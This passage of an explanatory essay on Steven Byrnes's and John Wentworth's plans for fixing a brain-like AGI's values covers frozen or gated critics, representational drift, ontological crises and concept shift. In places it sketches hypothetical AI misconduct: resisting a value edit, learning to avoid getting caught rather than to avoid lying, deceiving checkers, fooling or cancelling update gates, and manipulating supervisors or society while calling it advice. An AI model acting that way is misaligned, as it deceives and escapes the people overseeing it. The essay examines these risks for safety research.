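For the second step, the agent might watch many videos while developers record which of its neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing". Those neurons could represent a person saying the words, so Byrnes would have researchers check when else they fire and what they connect to. The agent also has to understand flourishing before it becomes able and willing to resist the edit.

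Byrnes said in 2023 that he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and he has since become more pessimistic about it. Besides human flourishing, he has mentioned narrower possible targets, such as obeying the law or inventing a better solar cell.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022), John Wentworth assumes that a capable trained system will contain a general search process, which accepts a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, and will have learned concepts close to the ones people use. He proposes that researchers find the search process and the concept they want the system to pursue, then connect the two. In Byrnes's plan, programmers would already know where to make the edit, because they would have written the planner and critic themselves.

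In 2024, the alignment researcher Seth Herd grouped these two ideas with the practice of giving a language-model agent its goal in plain English, and called them all "goals selected from learned knowledge". In each case the system learns its concepts by whatever method works best, and people then choose one of those concepts as its goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead builds a goal from rewarded examples, which is a little like teaching someone the word "kindness" only by pointing at kind acts. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Herd describes Byrnes's plan as one of two that stand out as specific and practical. The "taxes" are the extra burdens of making a system safe.

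Wentworth sees the main advantage as eliminating the inner alignment problem, in which a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. Developers would set the goal directly, but they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

An agent with a fixed goal can still become more capable. If it values human flourishing and learns that a cheap drug prevents blindness, it can plan to distribute the drug without acquiring a new desire. A completely frozen critic could not update the values of means to an end, as the value equation requires, so the planner would have to work them out each time. Byrnes accepts that this might make the agent less capable, depending on how much it relies on foresight rather than stored shortcuts. For example, an agent that placed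 no value on charging its battery would have to reason from charging to human flourishing whenever the battery ran low. He would therefore let the agent form desires for useful steps, but keep them too weak to override the installed desire.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts Wentworth's assumption about search. He argues in the comments that search is inefficient without shortcuts, and that the best shortcuts tend to be specific to a goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is likely to win would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination.

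The objection is weaker against Byrnes's plan, since his planner is designed to work with whatever values the critic assigns. But the agent would still have habits that formed before the edit to serve other goals.

### A fixed readout of a changing code

Suppose the world model represents each concept as a pattern of activity in two neurons, x₁ and x₂. The critic multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds the results:

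V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear readout computes a concept's value as a weighted sum of the numbers in its code. If the code for human flourishing is (1, 0) and the developers install the weights (1, 0), human flourishing has a value of 1. Praise from users has the code (0, 1), so its value is 0.

Suppose further learning rotates the whole code clockwise by an angle θ while the weights stay frozen. The code for flourishing becomes (cos θ, −sin θ), with a value of cos θ, and the code for praise becomes (sin θ, cos θ), with a value of sin θ.

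| Rotation of the code | Value of human flourishing | Value of praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |

After a rotation of 60 degrees, the agent prefers praise to flourishing, and after 90 degrees it places no value on flourishing. It may still understand both concepts as well as before, because a rotation leaves the relations between them unchanged. Checking only the critic's weights would not reveal the problem, because they have not changed.

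Some changes to the code have no effect on the value. If there were a third neuron with a weight of 0, the code for flourishing could change from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 2) and its value would still be 1. Neuroscientists call the set of changes that don't affect a readout its null space. In a network with thousands of neurons, most of a random change to the code falls in the null space of any single readout. But if random changes keep accumulating, the small parts outside the null space eventually add up to a significant change in the value.

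### Representational drift in the brain

The brain's codes change in this way even for a task that an animal has mastered. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported on mice that had spent weeks learning to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a pattern on the walls. Individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in navigation, were active at particular places in the maze. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one place, 60% changed it within two weeks and 80% within the 30 days of the study, yet the mice performed as well as ever. Neuroscientists call this change in the code representational drift. It can happen without any change in what the animal wants.

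In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found similar changes in the mouse piriform cortex, which is part of the system for smell. They trained a linear classifier to identify odours from the neurons' activity on the first day. After 32 days, the classifier did little better than chance, although a newly trained one could still tell the odours apart. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise the neurons' responses to it. Frequent exposure to an odour slowed the drift, but only while the exposure continued. *Wider Than the Sky* (2025) notes that the piriform cortex lacks the orderly maps of the visual and auditory systems, and argues that this flexibility suits the unpredictable chemistry of smells.

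Drift is stronger in some brain areas than in others. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports that odour responses in the bulb, which sends signals to the piriform cortex, stayed relatively stable over months. In people, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code in the human insula* (2025) reports that a decoder trained on one day's brain scans was worse at identifying tastes on another day. This drop was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant drop for odours. The contrast between the bulb and the piriform cortex in mice suggests that a readout close to the senses may be easier to freeze than one deeper in the learned cortex. This would favour freezing an innate reward function that takes its inputs from sensors.

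Nobody has settled why codes drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals sample their surroundings. If a mouse looks at a different part of a picture, its neurons may respond differently without any change in how its brain represents the picture. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism that needs no changes in the synapses, so stopping synaptic learning might not prevent drift.

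### How a readout can keep up

Representational drift may do less damage than you would expect from the number of neurons that change. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed Driscoll's recordings to test how well a linear readout could track a mouse's position, speed and direction. A readout fitted on one day could locate the mouse to within about 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. Its errors were larger on other days and grew with the number of days in between.

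Rule and colleagues then fitted a single readout to several days at once. In all four mice it worked much better than it would have if the drift had been random, though not as well as a new readout for each day. Much of the drift was therefore in directions that a suitable readout could ignore. But some was not, and they conclude that drift "will eventually destroy any fixed-weight readout".

A readout that could change its weights did much better. Changing them by about 12–25% per recording session brought its accuracy close to that of a new readout each day. With a simple learning rule that corrected the weights after each error, a change of about 10% a day matched the best fixed readout. When Rule and colleagues pooled the recordings into an artificial population of 1,238 neurons, the necessary change fell below 4% a day. A cortical neuron usually has more inputs than the 100 to 200 neurons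 they recorded in each mouse, so it might need only small adjustments.

More recent work also supports compensation. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in the parietal and visual cortex does not resemble an accumulation of small random steps. They show that when drift comes in abrupt jumps, each affecting a small group of cells, an adaptive readout can stay more stable by relying on the cells that haven't jumped while it adjusts to the others.

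All of this is better news for a brain than for a designer who has frozen a critic. To compensate for the 60-degree rotation, the critic would have to use an update like this:

w ← w + (target − V)x

The target for flourishing is 1 and its present value is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the weights change from (1, 0) to about (1.25, −0.43). Flourishing is worth 1 again, but praise is still worth 0.87. A second update, with a target of 0 for praise, changes the weights to (0.5, −0.87) and restores both values. Both weights have changed to keep the agent's values the same, so a designer who wanted to preserve the meaning of a value would have to let the weights change.

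The update also requires the right answer. In the maze, this was the mouse's actual position. An ordinary critic gets it from the reward function, but here the designer has deliberately cut off that source. A person or another system would have to keep identifying the concept of flourishing as its code changed. Wentworth acknowledges this difficulty during training, when he expects developers to have to retarget the search regularly.

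Programmers might be able to prevent representational drift in an artificial agent. They could give each concept a permanent identifier and attach the value to that, or penalise the world model for changing the code of any concept the critic uses. Even if these measures worked, the agent could still change its mind about what counts as an example of a concept.

### Ontological crises

In a concept shift, the code may stay the same while the concept comes to cover different things, as "healthy food" did for the woman who studied nutrition. The agent's picture of the world can also change so much that the concept no longer has an obvious place in it.

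de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology, in this sense, is an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. If an agent's goal refers to the states or objects of one ontology and the agent adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined. de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined objects. It has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan anything.

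De Blanc translates the goal. Let U be the utility function, which gives a number to each state in the old ontology, and let φ be a function that maps each state in the new ontology to one or more states in the old. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ so that the two ontologies' predictions of the agent's observations and the effects of its actions match as closely as possible.

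He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched the ends with the ends:

| Square in the new corridor | Corresponding square in the old corridor |
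|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore stand on the fifth square, which agrees with common sense. But the answer is clear partly because the goal was at an end of the corridor, where the agent sees something distinctive. If the goal had been the old second square, the same translation would have given a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the third, and it isn't obvious that the third should be worth anything. Human flourishing is presumably closer to this less clear case.

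de Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject and lists its limits. It works only for a certain class of ontologies, and it would take far too much computation for large ones. It also uses both ontologies in an explicit form, whereas a brain-like agent would have a huge, unlabelled world model that changed a little every day.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, because those stay the same kind of thing when its beliefs change. This is an argument for freezing the innate reward function rather than the critic. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because developers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate. A frozen critic's values refer to the world more directly, but they depend on concepts that the agent may later replace.

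### Why flourishing seems easy to extend

Byrnes regards concept shift as the major danger of updating an agent's desires too little. He describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that usually occur together but may not in unfamiliar cases. Suppose the agent's concept of flourishing is the average of four things: pleasure, health, freedom and friendship. An ordinary good life scores 3 on each. The agent then invents a way to keep people permanently sedated in bliss, which scores 16 for pleasure, 4 for health and 0 for the others, an average of 5. Sedation therefore scores higher than an ordinary good life under the frozen value, which had worked well for every life the agent had encountered before.

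In a more realistic example from Byrnes, an agent that wants to be helpful has the chance to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person would think about it from several angles, notice how each made her feel, and eventually reach a view. Byrnes doesn't know what the agent would do. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its confused old concept with new ones that have no value attached, which would leave it indifferent.

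He thinks people underestimate the difficulty because words like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" are partly synonyms for "good". When someone asks a woman whether a strange future society would be flourishing, she imagines living in it and says yes if her innate drives make it seem good to her. The concept seems to extend reliably to new cases because she judges each one with the same drives she would use to judge whether anything is good. An agent with an installed value for flourishing has learned which things people describe with the word, but it lacks those drives. Developers could supply them, but they would then be back to designing a reward function.

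If this is right, freezing the critic would affect a woman and an agent differently. Her reward function would still respond to new possibilities, even if those responses no longer had a lasting effect. The agent would have only the associations that its concept happened to include at the time of the edit.

Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect an agent with a badly extended concept to scheme against people and kill them all. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more extreme outcomes, partly because he thinks many ordinary moral concepts rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would clear up. He admits that this is more of an impression than an argument.

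### Manipulation and free will

Byrnes examined some of these concepts in May 2026, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It seems safer to value than flourishing because it leaves the difficult decisions to people. It still requires a distinction between giving people good advice and manipulating them, because an agent could respect every decision its supervisors made and get its way by changing what they wanted.

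He argues that people draw this distinction using an intuitive picture of free will, in which a person's desires cause her actions but have no causes of their own. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will, so we say Bob manipulated him. If the man presses it because he wants to, we trace the action no further than his own will.

An agent that could predict people well would have no such place to stop, because it would see that a supervisor's deepest wishes depend on her biology, her circumstances and what others have told her, including the agent itself. Even a true and relevant fact can change what someone wants. As the agent's model of people improved, it would become harder to say which of the agent's influences on them were manipulation. A frozen aversion to manipulation would then be attached to a concept that no longer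 referred to anything definite.

People are a counterexample, since many of them are reliably helpful despite using the same flawed picture. Byrnes compares this to the way the moon seems to follow him as he walks at night, a harmless illusion that wouldn't stop someone from calculating lunar trajectories for NASA. An early AGI might likewise keep the ordinary notion of free will and get a lot done. But the NASA engineer would use physics for her calculations and ignore the illusion. By the same reasoning, an agent that became expert at influencing people might stop using the concept of manipulation when planning. Byrnes adds that people who are good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An agent could similarly shift a society's norms towards its own goals while classifying every step as helpful advice.

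Wentworth suspects that corrigibility has a precise form. In the comments, he argues that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The part working on a small problem could often do better by taking over resources from the rest, but an intelligence whose parts kept doing this would perform poorly. A capable agent must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another, and perhaps many different agents would arrive at the same solution. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it doesn't show what the solution is.

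Byrnes replies that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds. Someone who needs to dry a sweater before going out won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she is still thinking about how she wants to look. Wentworth answers that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Even if he is right about the parts of a mind, the agent would still have to apply the same restraint to people, and the argument doesn't show that it would.

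### What language models show

Beren Millidge is more optimistic about moral concepts in general. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he points out that models such as Claude Opus can already use moral intuitions to reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations. Those intuitions come from a mixture of the text the models learned from and later training on a written set of principles. Millidge doesn't see why an AGI couldn't consult them much as people consult their social instincts.

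Byrnes anticipated part of this. He argues that a strange science fiction scenario isn't new to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. A truly new situation would be more like the modern world to an ancient Egyptian. But he also concedes that the way he was thinking about extending moral concepts might have been wrong. He agrees that today's language models are basically fine, and he attributes this mainly to their imitation of human writing. He expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and to play no part in a brain-like agent.

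The success of language models is also limited evidence about this freeze, because developers freeze an ordinary language model's moral intuitions together with the concepts they apply to. When the model judges a new case well, that shows that fixed values can extend to new inputs through fixed concepts, but not that the values would still work if the concepts kept changing.

Millidge himself doubts that people extend their morality reliably. An ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of modern life, partly because hardly anyone now worships Ra. The Egyptian might approve after enough reflection, but Millidge notes that we, who hold modern values, would naturally think so. He can suggest only one general solution, which is very conservative. Developers would freeze both the values and the representations they are based on.

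Freezing concepts along with the critic would prevent representational drift and concept shift in those concepts, but the agent would also keep any mistakes they contained. In 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could damage the ozone layer. An agent with a concept of safety frozen in 1970 might have kept approving of them.

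Developers could limit this drawback by freezing a copy of the old concepts together with the critic while a separate world model continued to learn. The agent would translate its plans into the old concepts for the critic to evaluate. Even without the concept of ozone chemistry, the critic could rate the gases as harmful if the translation described the skin cancer they would cause. But a misleading or incomplete translation could make a terrible plan look harmless, and some new possibilities might have no good description in the old terms. This is de Blanc's problem again, with a learning system doing the translation.

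### Concepts precise enough to survive

Developers could instead look for concepts that won't need reinterpreting. Byrnes associates this hope with Jeremy Gillen and others who work on natural abstractions. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes Wentworth's hypothesis that many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. If so, the concepts people care about might be easy to find in an agent and likely to persist as it learned more. *The pointer resolution problem* replies that a system's concepts could correspond to what we care about and still be very fuzzy.

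The concept of temperature survived when physicists adopted quantum mechanics because they could define it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, which doesn't require classical atoms. An agent that had defined temperature by the average energy of atomic motion would have done well at room temperature but gone wrong near absolute zero, because quantum particles keep some motion however cold they are. The two definitions had seemed interchangeable before quantum mechanics, so a designer would have had to choose the right one before knowing why it mattered.

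Byrnes doesn't think the search for precise concepts is obviously hopeless, but he sets three conditions. The concept must stay precise in every future the agent could bring about, it must be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and pursuing it must help society withstand other, hostile AI systems. He knows of no concept that meets all three. The amount of diamond in the world, for example, is fairly precise, but an agent that cared only about that would be dangerous to everyone. Flourishing sounds safer mainly because people fill in its meaning for themselves.

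The condition about possible futures is especially hard to meet, because new technology can make a precise concept vague. For most of history, doctors could treat the end of heartbeat, breathing and brain function as a single event, since each soon led to the others. Mechanical ventilators separated them, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death based on the brain. An agent with a frozen aversion to death might have had no difficulty applying it before ventilators existed, and a capable agent could itself invent many technologies that make its concepts vague.

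## Pausing some value updates and allowing others

If a designer freezes the critic for good, the agent's values stay attached to concepts that may stop fitting the world. If the critic is always free to learn, those values may drift towards loopholes in the reward function. A middle course is to let the critic learn only under certain conditions. In the temporal-difference rule, this takes one extra factor:

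V(s) ← V(s) + gα[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The gate g is 1 (open) when the conditions hold and 0 (closed) otherwise. While the gate is closed, the agent still uses its value estimates but doesn't update them. Ordinary learning is the case where g is always 1, and the critic is frozen if g is always 0. Animals seem to have several gates like this, though what opens them varies widely.

### Imprinting

Like goslings, newly hatched chicks imprint on the first conspicuous moving object they see, learning to recognise it and becoming attached to it. According to the review *Filial Imprinting*, young animals show this learning when they can tell a familiar individual from a new one.

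Experimenters in Japan measured how long the opportunity lasts. They kept chicks in the dark after hatching, then placed them in front of a rotating yellow Lego block for two one-hour sessions. Afterwards, each chick could walk towards the yellow block or a red one. Chicks trained in their first three days preferred the yellow block, but those that spent four days in the dark before training did not.

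A thyroid hormone called T3 opens this gate. Training makes blood vessels in the brain convert more of another thyroid hormone into T3, and trained chicks had 1.7 times as much T3 in their brains as chicks left in the dark. Blocking the conversion impaired imprinting. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks four to six days old usually can't imprint, but they can about half an hour after an injection of T3. By day 8, an injection no longer helped. Caffeine didn't reopen the gate on day 4, so the hormone probably did more than wake the chicks up.

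Imprinting seems less final in the experiments than in Byrnes's sketch of the gosling, where the learning stops permanently, or in *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, which describes it as self-terminating. Chicks that had imprinted on the yellow block on day 1 could learn to prefer a red one on day 4, and they still remembered the yellow block. Chicks with no earlier training could not learn the new preference on day 4, so early learning had kept later imprinting possible. If a chick's surroundings change in its first week, it can apparently add a second attachment without losing the first.

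The gate affects more than attachment. Chicks given T3 on day 1 were better on day 4 at learning to peck a blue bead for water. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018) linked the hormone to chicks' inborn preference for things that move like animals, which probably helps them choose a hen over a Lego block. A designer who reopened such a gate to correct one value could make others changeable too.

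### Nets around fear memories

A mouse that hears a burst of white noise before each of several electric shocks learns to freeze at the noise. Experimenters can then play the noise without shocks until the mouse stops freezing, a procedure called extinction. In adult mice, the fear often comes back weeks later or when the mouse returns to the place where it was shocked, but in very young mice it doesn't. In adults, extinction seems to add a memory that the noise is safe without removing the memory that it is dangerous.

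The difference appears around the time perineuronal nets form in the amygdala. These meshes of proteins and sugars surround certain neurons. Nabel and Morishita (2013), in *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, report that the number of nets in the mouse amygdala rises between days 16 and 23. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues tested whether the nets protect fear memories. According to Yong (2009), in *The guardians of fear*, they injected three-month-old mice with an enzyme that dissolved the nets within a day. The treated mice still learned to fear the noise, but extinction then worked about as fast as in young mice. Several weeks later they showed no fear, while much of the untreated mice's fear had returned.

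The enzyme worked only if the mice received it before they learned the fear. Akst's *Brain proteins make fears last* quotes the neuroscientist Gregory Quirk, who was not involved in the work, as saying that a treatment based on this would have to be given before the trauma. The nets therefore seem to affect how the brain stores the memory, so how easily a fear can be erased may be determined when it forms.

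The enzyme breaks down the nets' raw material as well as the nets. *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (Poli, Viglione and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects by using mice without a protein that helps assemble the nets. These mice have the usual amount of raw material but weaker nets. Ten of them and ten normal mice learned to fear a sound equally well, then went through two days of extinction. The normal mice froze much more than the mutants when they heard the sound again 7 and 42 days later. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because other mutants that waited nine days without extinction were as frightened as normal mice. But the mutants also had fewer nets in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in extinction, so the experiment doesn't show that the amygdala's nets alone made the difference.

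Recalling a memory may also allow its learned value to be updated. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which rats heard the frightening sound once, as a reminder, before extinction. If extinction began between ten minutes and an hour after the reminder, the fear did not return. In mice, a similar procedure worked on day-old fears but not month-old ones. Attempts to repeat the effect in people have had mixed success.

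Adult mice can therefore adapt when a danger passes, even though they keep the old fear. Keeping it is cautious, since the danger may come back. A designer could copy this by adding corrections to an agent's values without overwriting the originals, but an original value could then return in a new setting, as the mouse's fear does.

### Practice and performance in songbirds

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until his own matches it. As an adult he keeps checking his song when he sings alone. The University of Washington's *Fairhall lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study* reports that in young birds, dopamine rises after renditions that are closer to the eventual adult song, as one would expect if dopamine helps train the song.

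In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) simulated singing mistakes in adult male birds. About half the time a bird sang a particular syllable, a speaker played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like noise over it. In Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, dopamine fell after a distorted syllable and rose after an undistorted one. The researchers scored this difference and counted anything above 2 as an error signal. The score averaged 7.4 when the birds sang alone and 3.4 when the same birds sang to a female (19 brain hemispheres in 14 birds).

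During courtship, dopamine in Area X instead rose when the female called while the male sang. Recorded calls and knocking sounds had no reliable effect. Courtship also reduced thirsty males' dopamine responses to a light that signalled water.

The results of Roeser and colleagues fit a change in r, meaning what counts as reward, at least as well as a change in g in the gated rule. If g changed, a male would be able to correct his song when he practices alone and less able to when he has an audience. But the study measured dopamine, not learning, and the error signal shrank with an audience without disappearing. He may also learn from the female's calls, so he might be learning as much as before, but more from her calls and less from errors in his song.

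### Compassion for people who are absent

Byrnes proposes that a gate helps explain human compassion. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines that an all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a button. Pressing it would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of an intelligent alien too far away for him ever to see or hear. In return, Omega would permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses it. Omega returns every day with a worse offer, and by the tenth day the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

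Byrnes compares himself with an AGI in a laboratory. Its behaviorist reward function teaches it, through a series of slightly bigger violations, that breaking rules unnoticed is rewarding. Byrnes and the AGI both receive increasingly antisocial offers that carry no outside penalties, but only the AGI comes to want them.

Part of the explanation is that Byrnes finds it unpleasant to think about the dead aliens, which acts as a penalty. This doesn't explain how a feeling learned around other people survives when they are absent. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem has crude inborn detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When they detect someone, they train a Thought Assessor to recognise people. The assessor's learning rate drops to zero when nobody is detected, but it still responds to thoughts about people.

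Suppose the woman in the café often thinks about a friend who has moved abroad, and her assessor responds to the thought at strength 1. With no face or voice nearby, the inborn detectors return 0. If the assessor kept learning at a rate of 0.1, twenty such thoughts would reduce its response to 0.12, and she would soon feel almost nothing for anyone who wasn't nearby. If the gate is closed, the response stays at 1.

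This is still a hypothesis. Experiments have shown that newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns, and people do care about others they will never meet, but nobody has identified this assessor or observed its learning stop when other people leave. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified and claims only that it is part of the explanation. The animal research makes gates in general more plausible, but none of these examples involves a gate that opens whenever the thing to be learned about is present. In the finches, the presence of another bird weakens the error signal.

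Omega's offers are also imaginary, and a person might refuse the last one because of a moral principle learned from others. Compassion for absent people does change. For example, wartime propaganda can harden people against an enemy they have never met. Byrnes's account could allow for this, because propaganda may change how a person pictures the enemy without retraining the assessor. But then the gate protects only the assessor, and compassion can still fade as the world model changes.

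### Why stopping early is not enough

A simpler plan would be to stop all desire updates after a set time. Engineers often do something similar, called early stopping, when they train predictive models. A model of house prices first learns broad patterns, such as the effect of floor area, then starts to memorise quirks of the houses in its training data. Engineers stop training when its predictions for other houses begin to get worse.

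Early stopping would work for an agent's desires if the agent learned the intended goal before the loophole. John Wentworth described a hopeful scenario of this kind in 2020. Human values might be simpler for an agent to represent than the details of how people collected its training data, and noise in the training could then keep the agent from moving on to the more complicated goal.

Byrnes doubts that intended goals are reliably simpler. For an agent whose developers want it not to mislead people, he argues that "don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", because both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the agent to learn the second goal first, because getting caught is directly connected to the other person's annoyance, which the agent can observe. Its desire would then be wrong from the start, so there would be no good time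 to stop updating it. The same objection applies to other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights.

A small calculation makes early stopping look slightly better. Suppose the critic has one weight for lying and another for getting caught, and adds them to predict the penalty. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. People catch one lie in five and impose a penalty of 1. The table shows how strongly, on average, the agent comes to dislike lying and getting caught.

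| Lies told so far | Dislike of lying | Dislike of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The agent does acquire some dislike of lying itself, because every penalty follows a lie. This dislike peaks at 0.14, and uncaught lies then gradually erode it. If developers froze the agent's values at that peak, it would mind getting caught about twice as much as it minded lying, and every other desire would also be frozen at whatever stage it had reached.

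A selective gate does better in this example. Suppose the critic learns about lying only from statements that the developers have checked thoroughly enough to catch every lie. Lying and getting caught then always occur together, and each weight settles at 0.5. Lies outside the checks bring no penalty, but they no longer weaken the dislike of lying. This resembles Byrnes's account of compassion, in which the assessor learns while real people are there to correct it and keeps what it has learned when they leave. The gate depends on the checks being as good as the developers think. If the agent could deceive the people checking, it would again learn that some lies go unpunished.

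### Caps and rollbacks

Byrnes's plan for "mediocre alignment" could include a cap that keeps new desires from rivalling the installed one. Suppose the installed desire for human flourishing has a strength of 10 and each new desire is capped at 1. Twelve new desires that all favour the same plan could still outweigh it, so the cap would have to cover their total strength. Even capping the total at 1 would not prevent small harms. If the agent expects a plan to reduce flourishing by 5%, the installed desire counts only 0.5 against it, and a single new desire could outweigh that. An agent that made thousands of such choices could do a lot of damage without violating the cap.

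Developers could also inspect desire updates before they take effect. An agent might build itself a way to cancel updates at that stage, and developers could try to build one first. They might apply each batch to a copy of the agent, give the copy and the original the same test choices, and discard the batch if the copy chose worse. They would not have to understand every weight, but they would notice only changes that affected the test choices.

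Slow changes could also get through. If each batch weakened the agent's dislike of lying by 0.01%, no single batch would look alarming, but after 10,000 batches only 37% of the dislike would be left. The developers would have to compare the agent with a much older copy as well as with yesterday's. The older the copy, the more legitimate revisions the comparison would include, and someone would have to distinguish those from the drift.

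Rolling back the critic doesn't erase what the agent has discovered. Suppose the household robot tapes up the photograph of the smiling man, and its developers then reverse the resulting updates to its critic. The critic no longer assigns the photograph a high value, but the robot's world model still records that the photograph earned 60 an hour. If its planner applies the reward function directly to imagined futures, the robot will probably put the photograph up again.

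### The gate as part of the frozen rule

A designer who relies on a gate has to freeze the gate, which determines when the critic may learn, as well as the reward function. In the lying example, two agents with the same penalty ended up with very different attitudes to lying because one learned from every lie and the other only from checked ones. In software, the read-only file would have to contain both the reward function and the gate, and the developers would have to check both for tampering.

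The animal research also shows that a designer who copied only the steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem) would leave out some of the inborn rules that determine which values last. Perineuronal nets form in the amygdala, and thyroid hormone starts the chick's sensitive period for imprinting by acting on a part of the forebrain that learns. Genes presumably control much of the timing in both cases, but Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem.

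A gate can protect a bad value as effectively as a good one. A chick that sees a Lego block during its imprinting period can become attached to it, and an adult mouse can keep a fear weeks after it stops being useful. Reopening the gate may not help, since dissolving the perineuronal nets didn't help remove fears that had already formed. Developers would want a way to correct a value after its gate had closed, but anyone who gained control of it, including the agent, could use it to corrupt good values.

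The gate also has to detect when its conditions for opening are met. Suppose the household robot may learn about comfort only when the elderly man is present. If the gate checks with a camera, a photograph of him could open it. Adding sensors for his pulse and voice would make it harder to fool. But an agent that dealt with people mainly through text would almost never meet anyone in person, so a gate like the one Byrnes proposes would stay shut. Its developers could train a network to recognise real people from their messages, but that network might make mistakes, or the agent might learn to exploit it. An agent that understood the gate could also choose when to open it, for the same reasons it might avoid a first cigarette.

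Gating value updates helps more with representational drift than with concept shift. When the code for a concept changes, a frozen critic has no ground-truth signal to learn from. In Byrnes's account of compassion, every meeting with a real person provides that signal, so the assessor can keep up with gradual changes in how the brain represents people.

Those meetings can't correct the concept for cases that never arise in person. Byrnes supposes that Omega's aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they probably wouldn't trigger his inborn detectors even if he met them. He cares about them only because his learned concept of a person happens to include them. An agent with the same gate might exclude the aliens or include characters in a video game, and time spent with real people wouldn't necessarily change either judgement.
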